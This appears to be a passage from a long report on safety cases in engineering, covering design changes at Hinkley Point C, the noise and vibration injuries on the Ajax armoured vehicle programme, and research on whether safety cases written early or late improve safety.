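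Some changes that came too late for Flamanville were made early enough for other reactors. For example, the designers of the UK EPR added a short length of straight pipe to the main cooling circuit, which reduced the number of welds that inspectors could not fully examine. ONR understands that future EPRs will have this pipe too. The EPR2, the next version planned for France, also uses metal insulation.

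### Seven thousand design changes

EDF says adapting the reactor to British rules was expensive. When the government approved Hinkley Point C in 2016, EDF expected to finish it in 2025 for $23 billion. By January 2024, according to ENR's *UK Hinkley Point Nuclear Megaproject Faces New Delay, Cost Hike*, the company expected to finish between 2029 and 2031 for $39 billion to $43 billion.

In Construction Enquirer's *Hinkley C up to 3 years late and cost to soar* (2024), Stuart Crooks, the project's managing director, gave several reasons for the delay. He said the company had to train a new workforce, teach suppliers to build for the nuclear industry and "change our design to meet British regulations". He attributed about 15 months of the delay to the pandemic. EDF said the regulations led to 7,000 design changes and required 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete.

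ONR disputed in its *Hinkley Point C project update* (2024) that its requirements were the main reason for the extra steel and concrete. That September, The Times nevertheless reported that ONR had forced the developers to make all 7,000 changes. ONR (2024) quotes the passage in its reply.

By then ONR had already reviewed the figures with NNB GenCo's help, and it published the results in October. It could not obtain a breakdown of the 7,000. It believed that about 5,000 dated from the basic design work of 2014 to 2018 and another 2,000 from the detailed design stage in 2019. NNB GenCo had classed only 7 per cent of the later group as having a significant impact, or about:

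0.07 × 2,000 = 140

Even this group included changes that were significant only for cost or schedule. EDF and Areva had proposed 82 changes during the generic assessment, some in response to ONR's objections and some because of experience on other EPR projects.

NNB GenCo told ONR that the main construction contract needed about 21 per cent more concrete than a 2010 estimate. ONR attributed less than 5 per cent to building changes that resulted from the generic assessment. It put most of the rest down to conditions at the site, new buildings, lessons from other EPRs and precautions after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

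These figures show that reading EDF's numbers as a list of ONR's demands greatly exaggerates ONR's part. They don't show that the changes ONR asked for were cheap. ONR was reviewing its own conduct, and the volume of concrete is a poor measure of what a design change costs.

The revised architecture for the control systems, for example, needed more space and cooling. NNB GenCo said the effects of its ventilation work included doubling the protection system's cabinets from 18 to 36, dedicated backup ventilation, and an extra floor on two of the reactor's safeguard buildings, which house safety equipment. ONR says the floors added little concrete but accepts that redesigning the buildings took considerable effort. It had no figures for the cost of replacing the insulation and gives none for the control systems.

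ONR's better reply is a legal one, that EDF and Areva never argued that the cost of any of the changes was grossly disproportionate, even when the work turned out to be harder than they had estimated. They had also known about most of the regulator's concerns since the generic assessment, years before construction, and could have planned for them.

### The taskforce's findings and the reforms of 2026

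EDF may have kept quiet because it thought the changes were worth the money. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) suggests a less flattering explanation. It found that much of the industry is close to a monopoly and has little financial reason to cut costs or to challenge disproportionate decisions by regulators. The review comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton. The Prime Minister set up the taskforce to find ways of building nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without compromising safety.

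If this is right, the lack of objections from EDF is weak evidence that the changes were proportionate. Hold points could also discourage objections, because a company paying thousands of workers may accept an expensive change rather than argue about it for six months while waiting for permission to continue.

The taskforce called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. It found that regulators often make overly cautious decisions whose cost is out of proportion to the risk, and that several regulators may oversee one project with nobody in charge. It also blamed slow government departments and laws that put process before results. It acknowledged that regulation was not the only cause of delay, and said it did not intend to weaken nuclear safety.

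Its remedies included a national standard, set by the government, for how much risk is tolerable. The standard would be most useful early in a project, when designers could use it to decide whether to include a second barrier before they design the first. It would also give a company a clearer basis for refusing a change it considers excessive.

The taskforce also wanted safety cases to once again serve the companies that run nuclear plants, and to stop being "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". ONR's 2022 guide already described the primary purpose of a safety case as helping those companies manage their plants safely, so the complaint is about practice. Haddon-Cave had made a similar complaint about the armed forces.

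ONR (2025) welcomed the findings. Its chief executive, Mike Finnerty, agreed that regulators needed to work together more closely but told S&P Global that generic design assessment was an example of how they could do so effectively.

The government published its plan for the reforms three months after the review made its 47 recommendations, according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. The Treasury said the government was taking all of them forward. Its statement, as reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, promises one lead regulator for each nuclear project immediately and the remaining reforms by the end of 2027.

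Design changes at Hinkley Point C have continued into the later stages of the work. In June 2026, inspectors checked how NNB GenCo identifies, tracks and carries out changes during installation and commissioning. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) records a green rating for the company's compliance with the licence condition on such changes.

EDF can recover some of the cost of adapting the reactor by building it again. It plans to copy the Hinkley Point design at Sizewell C in Suffolk and expects this to save 20 per cent, according to *UK nuclear regulatory reform* by Linklaters, a law firm that worked on the Sizewell project. Each change to the copied design would reduce that saving. An inspector who finds a new hazard at Sizewell C will therefore face much the same difficulty as HSE did in 2009, because the layout can still change but the developer has good commercial reasons to keep it.

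## The Ajax armoured vehicle: safety work during development that did not stop the harm

Inspectors objected to the design of the Hinkley Point C reactor before it was built, and its designers changed it. Specialists also examined the Ajax, a family of British Army armoured vehicles, while its manufacturer was developing it. They began to doubt the vibration testing in 2014, six years before soldiers first went to a medical centre with symptoms. But nobody fixed the vehicle in time, and by December 2021 the Ministry of Defence had counted 310 people exposed to its noise and vibration.

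### A production order before the design was proven

In 2010 the Ministry of Defence hired General Dynamics to design the Ajax and demonstrate that it worked. In 2014, before that work was finished, it also ordered production of 589 vehicles in six variants, including a turreted version with a cannon and a troop carrier called Ares. According to the Ministry's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021), committing early secured £600 million of savings and a £125 million discount. David King, the Ministry's director of health and safety, who led the review, found that the demonstration work then fell behind but the production dates did not change.

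The Army's procedure divides a safety case into parts that roughly match the preliminary, interim and operational versions in the older defence scheme. Part 1 sets the safety requirements, Part 2 must show that the design is safe, and Part 3 must show that soldiers can operate the vehicle safely. Officials also issue a "Safety Advice Letter" for each trial, listing the precautions.

The Defence Secretary later asked a barrister, Sheldon, to examine how officials had handled the warnings about Ajax. *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023) and King's report give these dates for the main documents. DE&S, the Ministry's equipment organisation, signed or issued all of them.

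| Document | Who signed or issued it | When | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 2 safety case for Ares | General Dynamics and DE&S | 4 December 2019 | Supported the Army's trials |
| Safety Advice Letter | DE&S | 6 March 2020 | Trials from 9 March |
| Part 3 safety case | DE&S and the Army | July 2020 (Sheldon) or August 2020 (King) | Cavalry training from September |
| New Safety Advice Letter | DE&S | Early 2021 | Restart of trials under tighter limits |

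DE&S and General Dynamics signed the safety case for the design more than five years after the production order. The case was 13 months late and in its 20th version.

### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

General Dynamics issued internal safety notices about noise outside the vehicle in 2014 and inside it in 2016. Both times it concluded that the existing precautions were enough. The Ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, which advised the DE&S project team, had been questioning the planned vibration tests since 2014.

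In April 2018 a senior Dstl scientist formally told DE&S in a letter that the safety case report was unsound. He warned that if he was right, "any trial being conducted would potentially be unsafe". He told Sheldon that similar letters had stopped other programmes while people investigated. The team leader at DE&S said he had replied but could not establish the basis for the concerns. Sheldon found no sign that anyone forwarded the letter to the senior responsible owner, the officer accountable for the programme.

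DE&S issued its own safety notice that December, after crews on the manufacturer's trials had reported motion sickness. It called for a "design upgrade to reduce vibration" in the longer term. Until then, users were to work out how long they could safely drive by using a calculator, essentially a spreadsheet, that General Dynamics supplied. DE&S repeated the instruction in April 2019. King found no evidence that anyone fitted an engineering solution while soldiers were at risk. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2021), the government accepted that nobody had acted on the call for a design change.

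Dstl had 137 open concerns about the vehicle in January 2019 and 144 a year later, about half of them in its most serious category. In September 2019 the Army's safety specialists wrote in a brief that every variant was "NOT DEMONSTRABLY SAFE". They were worried mainly about electronics, software and power systems and did not mention noise or vibration. More broadly, they objected that DE&S and General Dynamics planned to control hazards through training and restrictions instead of removing them through engineering.

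### A calculator in place of a redesign

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard or contain it by design, because restricting how people work is less effective and protective equipment is less effective still. The Ajax programme relied on these weaker measures, which worked only if the calculator gave correct results.

Small errors matter a great deal with noise because decibels are logarithmic. The legal limit at a worker's ear is 87 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day. For a steady noise of L decibels at the ear, the permitted time is:

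T = 8 hours × 10^((87 − L)/10)

King reports maximum noise levels of about 117 decibels on Ajax vehicles. Without protection, a crew member would reach the limit at that level in:

8 hours × 10⁻³ ≈ 29 seconds

A headset that cut the noise by 30 decibels would allow a full day's exposure, but one that cut it by only 20 would allow 48 minutes. These figures assume constant exposure at the highest noise level, so a real day's driving would be less severe. Underestimating the noise by three decibels doubles the calculated permitted time. For vibration, the permitted time falls with the square of its strength, so doubling the vibration cuts the time to a quarter.

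The Part 2 safety case assumed that the Army's standard headset would block enough noise. But the headset was not classed as protective equipment, and DE&S had recorded concerns about its performance as early as 2017. General Dynamics was responsible for fitting it into the vehicle's communication system, while DE&S and another part of the Ministry were unsure which of them had to check the result. As on the Nimrod, the danger came from how the parts were combined. Using the headset with the communication system added noise, which King found the calculator had left out.

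DE&S acknowledged in the safety case that Ares was "not yet fully evidenced as Safe by Design" and listed 22 hazards for which it needed more evidence. It argued that limits on use would keep people safe in the meantime. These early vehicles would never go to war, the first users were expert trials crews, and DE&S could relax the limits as results came in.

This is a sensible way to deal with some hazards. The same safety case banned crews from carrying ammunition because nobody had tested how the vehicle's vibration would affect it, and crews could leave the ammunition behind. Noise and vibration were unavoidable when driving, however, so the only available limit was on how far, how fast and how long crews drove. Dstl refused to support even this qualified approval.

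### From the first trials to a complete stop

Crews found the problem as soon as they started driving the vehicles for long periods. During rehearsals for the trials in late 2019, their exposure to vibration exceeded the limit on each of the first three days, even when calculated with the manufacturer's calculator. The trials unit warned that the Army would "knowingly expose soldiers to what we believe to be excessive vibration". Its commanding officer wanted an engineering solution quickly and compared the existing plan to Chernobyl, where workers had entered a known hazard and had medical checks afterwards.

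In January 2020 Dstl warned DE&S in writing that the calculator might underestimate noise and vibration. General Dynamics says this criticism rested on a misunderstanding about what data the company had collected. In February the commanding officer called it "unethical" to rely on the company's unverified figures and advised against starting the trials. He agreed to go ahead after DE&S experts reassured him that the precautions were adequate and that General Dynamics would fit measuring instruments. The trials began on 9 March without the instruments.

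The project team had a reasonable argument for continuing to drive the vehicle, because it considered the crews' complaints anecdotal and needed measurements to persuade General Dynamics, which denied that vibration exceeded legal levels. A short test with instruments could have provided those measurements while exposing far fewer people than a programme of long missions. DE&S could have commissioned such tests in December. When it eventually asked the Institute of Naval Medicine to take measurements, in August 2020, the work took about three weeks.

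The trials resumed on 22 June after a break for the pandemic. Five soldiers went to the medical centre in July with possible vibration symptoms, and three more went in August with possible hearing loss. DE&S and the Army signed the Part 3 safety case that same summer, which let the Household Cavalry start training on the vehicles while the trials were still uncovering problems.

In its preliminary findings in September, the institute suggested reducing the top speed from 30 to 20 kilometres an hour, but nobody did this. On 9 November, after further noise tests, the senior responsible owner banned driving. In its full report a month later, the institute estimated that in the worst case a crew could exceed the legal limit for whole-body vibration in about an hour.

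Trials resumed in early 2021 with shorter driving times, lower speeds and better hearing protection. More soldiers reported symptoms, and on 25 June the Ministry stopped all use of the vehicles. Its later count of the 310 people exposed was as follows:

| Outcome by 9 December 2021 | People |
|---|---|
| Returned to duty with no health impact | 238 |
| Still under specialist care | 17 |
| Advised to limit exposure to noise in the long term | 11 |
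| Discharged, some for reasons related to hearing loss | 4 |
| Declined assessment or had not yet attended | 40 |

Seven of the 11 people with long-term restrictions had hearing problems before they worked on Ajax. King thought the vehicle might have contributed to hearing loss but could not yet establish a causal link.

### Contract terms and an "immovable" date

The contract required the vehicles to comply with Britain's general workplace laws on noise and vibration. DE&S staff told Sheldon that these laws were difficult to apply to a military vehicle, and that without more specific standards they struggled to hold General Dynamics to account. The company and the Ministry disputed many technical points, and Sheldon did not decide who was right. King is less neutral, concluding that General Dynamics had built what the Ministry maintained was a vehicle "not fit for purpose".

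The early production order also made design changes more expensive every month. Suppose that altering a finished vehicle costs £200,000 more than building it correctly. Changing the design after 20 vehicles are built then adds £4 million, and changing it after 200 adds £40 million. Sheldon points out that these costs count in the ALARP test, so a redesign became harder to justify as production continued.

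By late 2018 DE&S expected the first usable squadron in September 2021, not July 2020. The Army kept the July 2020 date but reduced the number and capability of the vehicles it would count towards meeting it. It planned to accept the vehicles in stages and upgrade them later, which gave everyone a reason to leave technical problems for a later version. By September 2019 the Army's programme director put the chance of a meaningful result by July 2020 at 10 per cent, but officials told the Ministry's leadership that the date was "challenging" and still "achievable".

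The Army wanted the vehicles quickly, partly because the ones they were replacing were over 40 years old and should have been retired in 2014. *Lessons from the Ajax Programme*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, puts the delays in the context of more than 15 years in which the Army and the Ministry had failed to follow through on armoured vehicle projects. Another delay would have been embarrassing as well as inconvenient. Sheldon concluded that time pressure played an important part in the decision to sign the Part 2 safety case and also influenced decisions to continue trials despite safety concerns.

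Parliament's auditor, the National Audit Office, warned of "significant challenges" in the programme, and the Public Accounts Committee called the Ministry's management "flawed from the outset", as quoted in UK Defence Journal's *Ajax what went wrong and whats going on*.

### Who could stop the trials

Dstl knew the technical problems well but could only advise. Senior members of the project team complained that Dstl's experts were perfectionists who seemed to think they held a "red card". In December 2019, Dstl staff asked their division head to consider withdrawing from the work. He decided they would have more influence by staying, and expected the people responsible for the safety case to deal with the concerns.

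The DE&S project manager was one of those people, and he was responsible for both safety and delivery of the vehicles. When Dstl and General Dynamics disagreed, he had to decide how much weight to give each. He could have refused to sign the Part 2 safety case, but that would have delayed his own project.

The commanding officer of the trials unit had a formal duty to keep risks to his crews tolerable. If he could not, he was supposed to refer the problem to a major general. He complained to several teams in early 2020 but did not formally refer the problem until June 2021. The major general told investigators that he first heard of it in September 2020. The commanding officer had also accepted the precautions in February, which allowed everyone else to treat the matter as settled.

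The Ministry's land safety regulator required vehicles to have safety cases but did not approve them. In spring 2020, some of the Army's safety specialists went outside their chain of command to give the regulator their evidence. The regulator issued a report, "Serious Safety Concerns with AJAX", in early May, then withdrew it within days because of doubts about the evidence and a lack of consultation. King wanted a stronger land regulator modelled on the Military Aviation Authority, which the Ministry had created after the Nimrod disaster.

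Official reporting also made the problem look smaller than it was. By November 2020 the trials unit had reported only 12 noise and vibration incidents to the Army's central reporting office. Its own spreadsheet eventually listed 75 for the year to June 2021. The two figures cover different periods, so the gap does not measure under-reporting exactly, but anyone relying on the central system would have seen little cause for alarm.

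Many people at lower levels thought they should solve problems themselves before troubling their superiors. Sheldon found no misconduct and blamed the organisation more than any individual. King thought the Army had tacitly expected soldiers to endure vibration and so had been slow to recognise it as an injury risk. Ministers first heard about the noise problem in November 2020, after the ban on driving.

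A staged safety case works only if someone is able and willing to act on it. On Ajax, the scientists and crews who most wanted a redesign could not order one, and the officials who could withhold a signature believed that restrictions would be enough.

### A staged procedure that ran late

The Ajax safety case lagged behind the design despite the staged procedure. DE&S and General Dynamics completed Part 2 for Ares as the first two vehicles arrived for the Army's trials, when the production line was already running. Members of the project team told Sheldon that the state of the evidence felt like a fait accompli. In practice, the document served much the same purpose as a retrospective safety case.

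This makes Ajax a poor test of developing a safety case alongside the design. Nobody can tell from it whether a finished Part 2 safety case in 2014 would have led to a quieter vehicle. That safety case could have exposed some of the causes King listed, such as the tracks, suspension and engine mountings, but not bad welds or loose bolts in vehicles that General Dynamics had not yet built. Instrumented prototypes might have shown both kinds of fault if the Ministry had waited for the results before ordering production.

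Ajax is better evidence about early warnings. In this case, knowing about the hazard early was not enough to protect the crews. The 2018 notice calling for a design upgrade came about a year before the Army's trials crews started driving the vehicles for long periods, so the Ministry had time to measure the vibration properly and delay the trials.

### Declared safe in 2025

In January 2023 the Ministry's most senior civil servant told MPs that there was a "workable solution" to the noise and vibration and that the vehicle had passed its user trials. *Ajax Lessons Learned Review* (Cartlidge, 2023) states that the Ministry accepted 15 of Sheldon's 24 recommendations outright and the rest in principle. The Ministry also promised real-time noise and vibration monitoring in future trials and said briefings should include dissenting views, according to Civil Service World's *MoD creates more routes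 for officials to raise safety concerns following review*.

Reports of new hearing damage and vibration injuries nevertheless appeared in 2025, as West noted. Before declaring a first squadron ready for operations that November, the defence minister asked senior officials for written assurances that the vehicle was safe, and Pollard (2025) told Parliament that the officials gave them. According to UK Defence Journal's *Ajax programme boss sacked after safety failures*, they told him Ajax was "demonstrably safe", which the Army's specialists had specifically denied six years earlier.

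On 22 November 2025, during Exercise Titan Storm, about 30 soldiers (33 or 35 in later accounts) reported noise and vibration symptoms. The minister paused the use of Ajax for training while the Army investigated (Pollard, 2025). In December he also stopped trials, and in January 2026 he withdrew the declaration of readiness. *'Angry is an understatement'* (Markson, 2026) reports that the senior responsible owner also lost the role after a review found that safety issues had not been raised at a high enough level.

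Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April that the Army's investigators had found a combination of causes behind the symptoms, rather than a single mechanism. A separate panel of 51 experts made 41 recommendations on subjects including maintenance, training, motion sickness and vibration. In July, after trials had restarted, the minister said in the Ministry of Defence's statement *The Armoured Cavalry Programme* (2026) that the panel agreed Ajax was safe "when operated and maintained within the correct parameters".

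That condition may be difficult to meet. The Ministry asked Jonathan Simcock, a specialist in major projects, to review the decision to declare Ajax ready. In findings published on 30 November 2026, he concluded that design and build faults had made the vehicles unreliable and "difficult to maintain" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*). If crews can't keep a vehicle within its safe limits under ordinary field conditions, a safety argument that depends on those limits gives them little protection.

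Simcock also found many of the same failings as Sheldon, even though the programme's leadership had completely changed. Lynch (2026) reported in *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* that soldiers had again been unable to get a proper hearing. Simcock found no evidence that leaders had knowingly concealed safety concerns from ministers, according to Fox and Lion's *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (2026). He put the failure down to optimism, poor communication and weak checking.

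The Ministry accepted the findings and added £2.2 billion to the programme, which will now cost more than £8 billion. Most of the new money is for maintenance and support that the Ministry says it had always planned, so the £2.2 billion is not the cost of correcting the design. Limited training has resumed. The package also includes more comfortable crew positions and a device that automatically keeps the tracks at the right tension. King had named track tension in 2021 as a source of noise and vibration. The device has yet to pass its trials, eight years after DE&S first called for a design upgrade.

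## What research shows about timing and the quality of safety cases

Most of the projects described so far became well known because they went wrong, cost too much or followed a disaster, so they may not be typical. No study seems to have compared a large group of safety cases begun early with a large group written late. The wider evidence is mainly engineers' experience, literature reviews and an unresolved argument about whether safety cases work at all.

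### A question to safety engineers

On 7 February 2014, Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at the University of York, asked specialists on the international System Safety Mailing List how often they had seen somebody correct a problem after a safety analysis showed that a finished or nearly finished design was not safe enough.

Rae himself answered that he had seen a lot of quantitative risk analysis of finished designs, but that it had led to corrections only when reviewers found problems the analysts had missed.

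Bertrand Ricque, a programme manager at the French company Sagem, replied from his experience of new gas terminals, petrochemical plants and refurbished power stations. He answered "Never" to the first part of the question, which asked whether he had seen anyone analyse a completed design. Without such an analysis, he said, nobody could conclude that the plant was unsafe or that it was safe enough. He added that the aim was always to avoid modifying anything. His reply is therefore evidence that companies skipped the analysis, but it doesn't show what happens when they do it late.

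Les Chambers, an engineer with railway experience, wrote that hazard analysis often had a major effect on hardware and software architecture when its results went into the design. He advised customers to ask for the safety case in instalments: after the requirements analysis, after the architectural design and at the end of the project. This is close to the staged safety case in the old defence standard. His account doesn't answer Rae's question, though, because he was describing early analysis.

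In another discussion that month, Chambers described a safety case he had written for the environmental controls of an underground railway in Asia. The project employed 50 people for three years. They identified hazards from the start, acted on them and recorded the evidence in a hazard log. At the end, Chambers checked that they had dealt with every hazard and wrote the safety case as a summary. This safety case would count as late if classified by the date on its cover, although most of the work behind it was done early.

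None of these engineers gave numbers. They chose to reply, they relied on memory, and Rae admitted that he had asked because he already suspected the answer. Even a careful count from one career would settle little. Suppose an engineer has seen 20 late analyses and none of them led to a correction. If each has the same chance p of leading to one, the 5 per cent limit from the Nimrod calculation gives:

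(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.14

As many as one late analysis in seven could lead to a correction, and the engineer could still have missed them all by chance.

Testimony is more useful for disproving a claim that something never happens. Rae had seen reviews of late analyses lead to corrections, so a late analysis can change a design. This fits the offshore record, in which operators altered platforms already in operation after the regulator's assessors asked questions.

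Rae later wrote that much quantitative analysis produces "evidence without improvement", because it makes a system safer only if it reveals a problem that somebody then fixes. Peter Bishop, chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, recommended trying to prove the claims in a safety case false. He pointed out that Britain's nuclear regulator requires checks, separate from the supplier's, that could in principle show that a claim is false.

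### Six industries compared

*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) draws on a review of six British industries: car manufacturing, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Between January and March 2011, an expert on each industry quickly searched its literature, using a common template. Two other experts checked each review, and the team discussed the findings at a workshop with people from industry and healthcare. The researchers acknowledge that rapid reviews can miss information and introduce bias.

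The researchers did not sort safety cases by when they were started, so they can't say whether early ones were better. Several of the faults they found resemble those of late cases. Some car companies treated the safety case as a store for documents they had already produced, while others emphasised that a timely argument could improve the car's development. In defence, people had sometimes not let safety cases influence what they did. Petrochemical companies risked paying consultants for a standard report that hardly involved the people running the plant. But a consultant can also write a useless report at the start of a project, so lateness can't explain all these faults.

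Sujan and colleagues say that industries adopted safety cases because it seemed sensible to write down the reasoning about safety, without empirical evidence that this made regulation more effective. Their admission carries some weight because two of them, Habli and Kelly, had spent years developing safety case methods at York.

The researchers also mention a study of oil and gas companies in Australia and New Zealand, where people still regarded safety cases as the most effective approach despite poor implementation. Airliner certification, however, does not require safety cases, yet airliners have an extremely low accident rate.

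British railways show why such comparisons are difficult. The government introduced safety cases in 1994, while it was privatising the industry. Serious train accidents per mile had been falling for years and continued to fall. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases probably helped to maintain the trend despite the disruption of privatisation. They may be right, but the figures would look the same if neither safety cases nor privatisation had affected safety.

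Interviews don't supply the missing evidence. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that little was known about safety experts' views on the benefits and difficulties of assurance cases. The offshore interviews covered only one industry, in which every company faced the same legal deadlines. Interviews can show what engineers think of safety cases, but engineers who have worked only on cases written after a system was built can't compare them with cases developed alongside the design.

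### Evidence collected for a deadline

*Misuse of safety cases* (Weits and Stanghellini, 2019), a presentation given mainly from the viewpoint of railway suppliers, explains in more detail how lateness does harm. It describes three ways of producing a safety case, called "collect", "pull" and "push". Under "collect", an outside consultant arrives towards the end of the project and gathers whatever documents exist. Under "pull", an employee works on the safety case during development but has to chase colleagues for evidence, and most of it still arrives at the end. Under "push", safety work is part of the engineering from the start and supplies results to the safety case throughout.

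They illustrate "pull" with an imaginary conversation. The safety manager asks the tester when a large number of postponed tests will run. The tester doesn't know, because the test equipment isn't available. Much later, with the safety case due in a month, the project manager offers extra staff and asks which tests are "minimally needed for the safety case". By then nobody is asking which tests would be most likely to reveal a dangerous fault.

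According to Weits and Stanghellini, engineers who leave evidence until the deadline check outside information less thoroughly and take shortcuts. They also discover some technical problems after the project has fixed the version of the system that the safety case covers, and then have to give users restrictions and workarounds, much as the Ajax team did. Once the safety case is complete, managers become reluctant to change anything, including features unrelated to safety, and the workarounds accumulate.

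The presenters blame this partly on how managers measure progress. Managers can easily check whether a safety case is finished and whether an independent assessor has accepted it, but they find it harder to tell halfway through a project whether the safety work is going well, so they begin pressing for cooperation only when the deadline approaches. "Push" depends on safety managers who will block the next step when necessary. The presenters also wonder how to stop "safety" from taking over the whole project.

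"Pull" is a warning for researchers studying timing, because a project can employ a safety manager from its first month and still collect nearly all its evidence in the last. They would therefore need to know when each piece of evidence arrived and whether anyone could still change the design then.

The presentation opens with a joking disclaimer that it is "a work of fiction", and its authors admit that it is rather black and white. They name no projects and give no counts. Their account is plausible and could guide a study, but we can't use it to estimate how often railway suppliers behave this way.

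### Do safety cases work at all?

In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) warned that safety cases could lose their legitimacy for lack of evidence. They found almost no serious research into whether the money and effort a company spends on a safety case would do more good if spent on other safety work. The main study of effectiveness, by Rinehart and colleagues for NASA, relied on published literature and practitioners' self-reports in interviews. Accounts of large projects that had used safety cases were "little more than detailed anecdotes".

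The three researchers reject the common criticism that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development. The researchers who shaped the method at York and Adelard had insisted since the 1990s on making it part of the design process. This shows that late writing isn't inherent in the method, but many companies still do it. Inge, Gardner and Brooking (2024) complain in *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems* that "all too often" people write safety cases as extra documents for products that already exist. Two of these authors work for the Ministry of Defence's equipment organisation, so they were describing practice in their own field.

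Habli and colleagues think researchers should first explain, step by step, how a safety case is supposed to make a system safer, and then test that explanation against rival ones, such as that safety cases mainly take money away from more useful work. They expect the results to depend on circumstances. For instance, a study might find that designers change their minds when the writers of a safety case notice contradictions, but only if the designers respect those writers.

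They sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare three ways of justifying its safety: an explicit argument, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that the usual aviation software standard requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well the engineers understood how software failures could endanger the aircraft. They would then count safety incidents caused by the software over five years. The study would cover a conventional braking system and a system that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground, because a more rigorous argument may help with unfamiliar technology but add little for familiar technology.

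The same approach would suit a study of timing, because accidents are too rare to be the only measure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers need roughly this many systems in each group:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of systems in each group that experience the event. Suppose 1 per cent of systems with late safety cases have a serious accident within ten years, and starting early halves this to 0.5 per cent. The study would need about 4,700 systems in each group. If researchers instead measured whether the safety case led to a design change, and the true figures were 20 per cent for late cases and 50 per cent for early ones, they would need only about 36 systems in each group.

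Counting design changes also has a weakness, because a change may be trivial or even harmful. Researchers would have to judge how each change affected a hazard, which would require access to confidential projects. For this reason, Habli and colleagues consider case studies and observation more practical than controlled experiments. No company is likely to pay to develop a safety case twice so that researchers can compare the results.

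### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, thinks the trouble with safety cases begins with the task itself, because people asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for support and overlook evidence against it. She makes this point in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), where she uses the term "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe. Leveson (2014) repeated it on the mailing list, in a thread about a New York Times article on chemical accidents. She added that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect, and that reviewers have the same confirmation bias as the writers.

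If she is right, starting earlier does not remove the problem, because the writer of a preliminary safety case may just defend the conclusion for longer. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that, according to research, it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

Psychologists have found since the 1970s that the layout of a fault tree can lead people to overlook what is missing from it. Matthew Squair, an Australian engineer, wrote on the list that he saw no reason why diagrams of safety arguments would be different. A neat diagram could hide a missing hazard just as easily at the start of a project as at the end.

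Leveson wants hazard analysis to drive the design instead. For the aircraft brakes with two control units, the writer of a safety case may start from the claim that the units fail independently and look for evidence of it. A hazard analyst starts by asking how both could fail together, which leads more directly to a shared connector or a programming error, and then asks the designers to remove it. In a 2020 white paper listed on *Nancy's White Papers*, Leveson criticized the effort people put into assuring that a system is safe after its design is complete. She and Kelly agree on this, but they disagree about whether writing a safety argument helps engineers do safety work during design.

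She also doubts that regulators can judge such arguments, because each company may choose its own methods and regulators would have to understand them all. By her figures, Norway had about 100 people auditing 105 offshore installations, while American agencies shared about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She fears that under an American safety case regime, regulators would accept arguments because they sounded good.

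### Replies from advocates

Peter Wilkinson answered Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, written in 2011 and revised in 2014. He had helped develop the offshore regime at HSE and was later the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so he was partly defending his own work. He accepted the danger of confirmation bias and said that Britain and Australia rely on rigorous challenge from the regulator to counter it. His answer fits Rae's experience of reviews but does not rebut Leveson's point that reviewers may share the bias.

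Wilkinson also quotes a 2003 study of the British offshore rules by the consultancy Vectra, which found that some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way until they had to write a safety case. This would be a benefit even on an old platform. However, Vectra was reporting how people perceived the rules, and a structured hazard analysis without a safety case might have had the same effect.

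Other engineers questioned whether the bias was unique to safety cases. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why the people who certify airliners would not suffer from it "in spades". In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to the same list reported knowing companies that presented the same case for the same equipment in aviation certification and in safety case proceedings. The contributor saw no systematic difference in how the assessors worked. If such double assessments are common, researchers could get better evidence than anyone's impression by comparing what the two groups of assessors find.

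Advocates have also tried to make challenging the safety case part of the method. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want developers to search for "defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, as they develop the case, and to record how they resolved each one. Hawkins (2025) also requires challenges at every step, and adds independent reviews that can take place several times during development. He thinks the profession should make better use of its existing diagrams and software and doesn't need new ones.

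Hawkins demonstrates his method on a simplified insulin pump. In the 2020 paper, he and his colleagues had written that an illustrative example can explain a method but has "no external validity", meaning it doesn't show how the method performs on real projects. By that standard, his remedy for late and biased safety cases is promising but hasn't been tested in practice.

Squair would go further than Hawkins. He wanted "pitiless" reviews by people with no stake in the result, and said he would trust a safety case more if its writers had to argue that the system was unsafe. This would reverse the bias, though it could also produce long lists of unlikely dangers. Engineers could use both approaches by having one team argue that the system is safe and another argue that it is unsafe.

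### Why early and late safety cases are hard to compare

Even a large collection of safety cases would not allow a simple comparison, because early and late cases cover different kinds of systems. Late cases are more common for old equipment, which was designed to older standards and whose manufacturer may no longer exist. Inge and colleagues add that the writers are often consultants with little access to information about the equipment's design or use. Such a safety case may omit both good work by the original designers and real dangers in operation.

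An invented example shows how misleading a comparison could be. Suppose 80 per cent of safety cases are good when the design records are complete and 40 per cent are good when records are missing, whenever the writers start. Records are complete for 90 per cent of the early cases but only 20 per cent of the late ones. The proportions of good cases are then:

Early: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76

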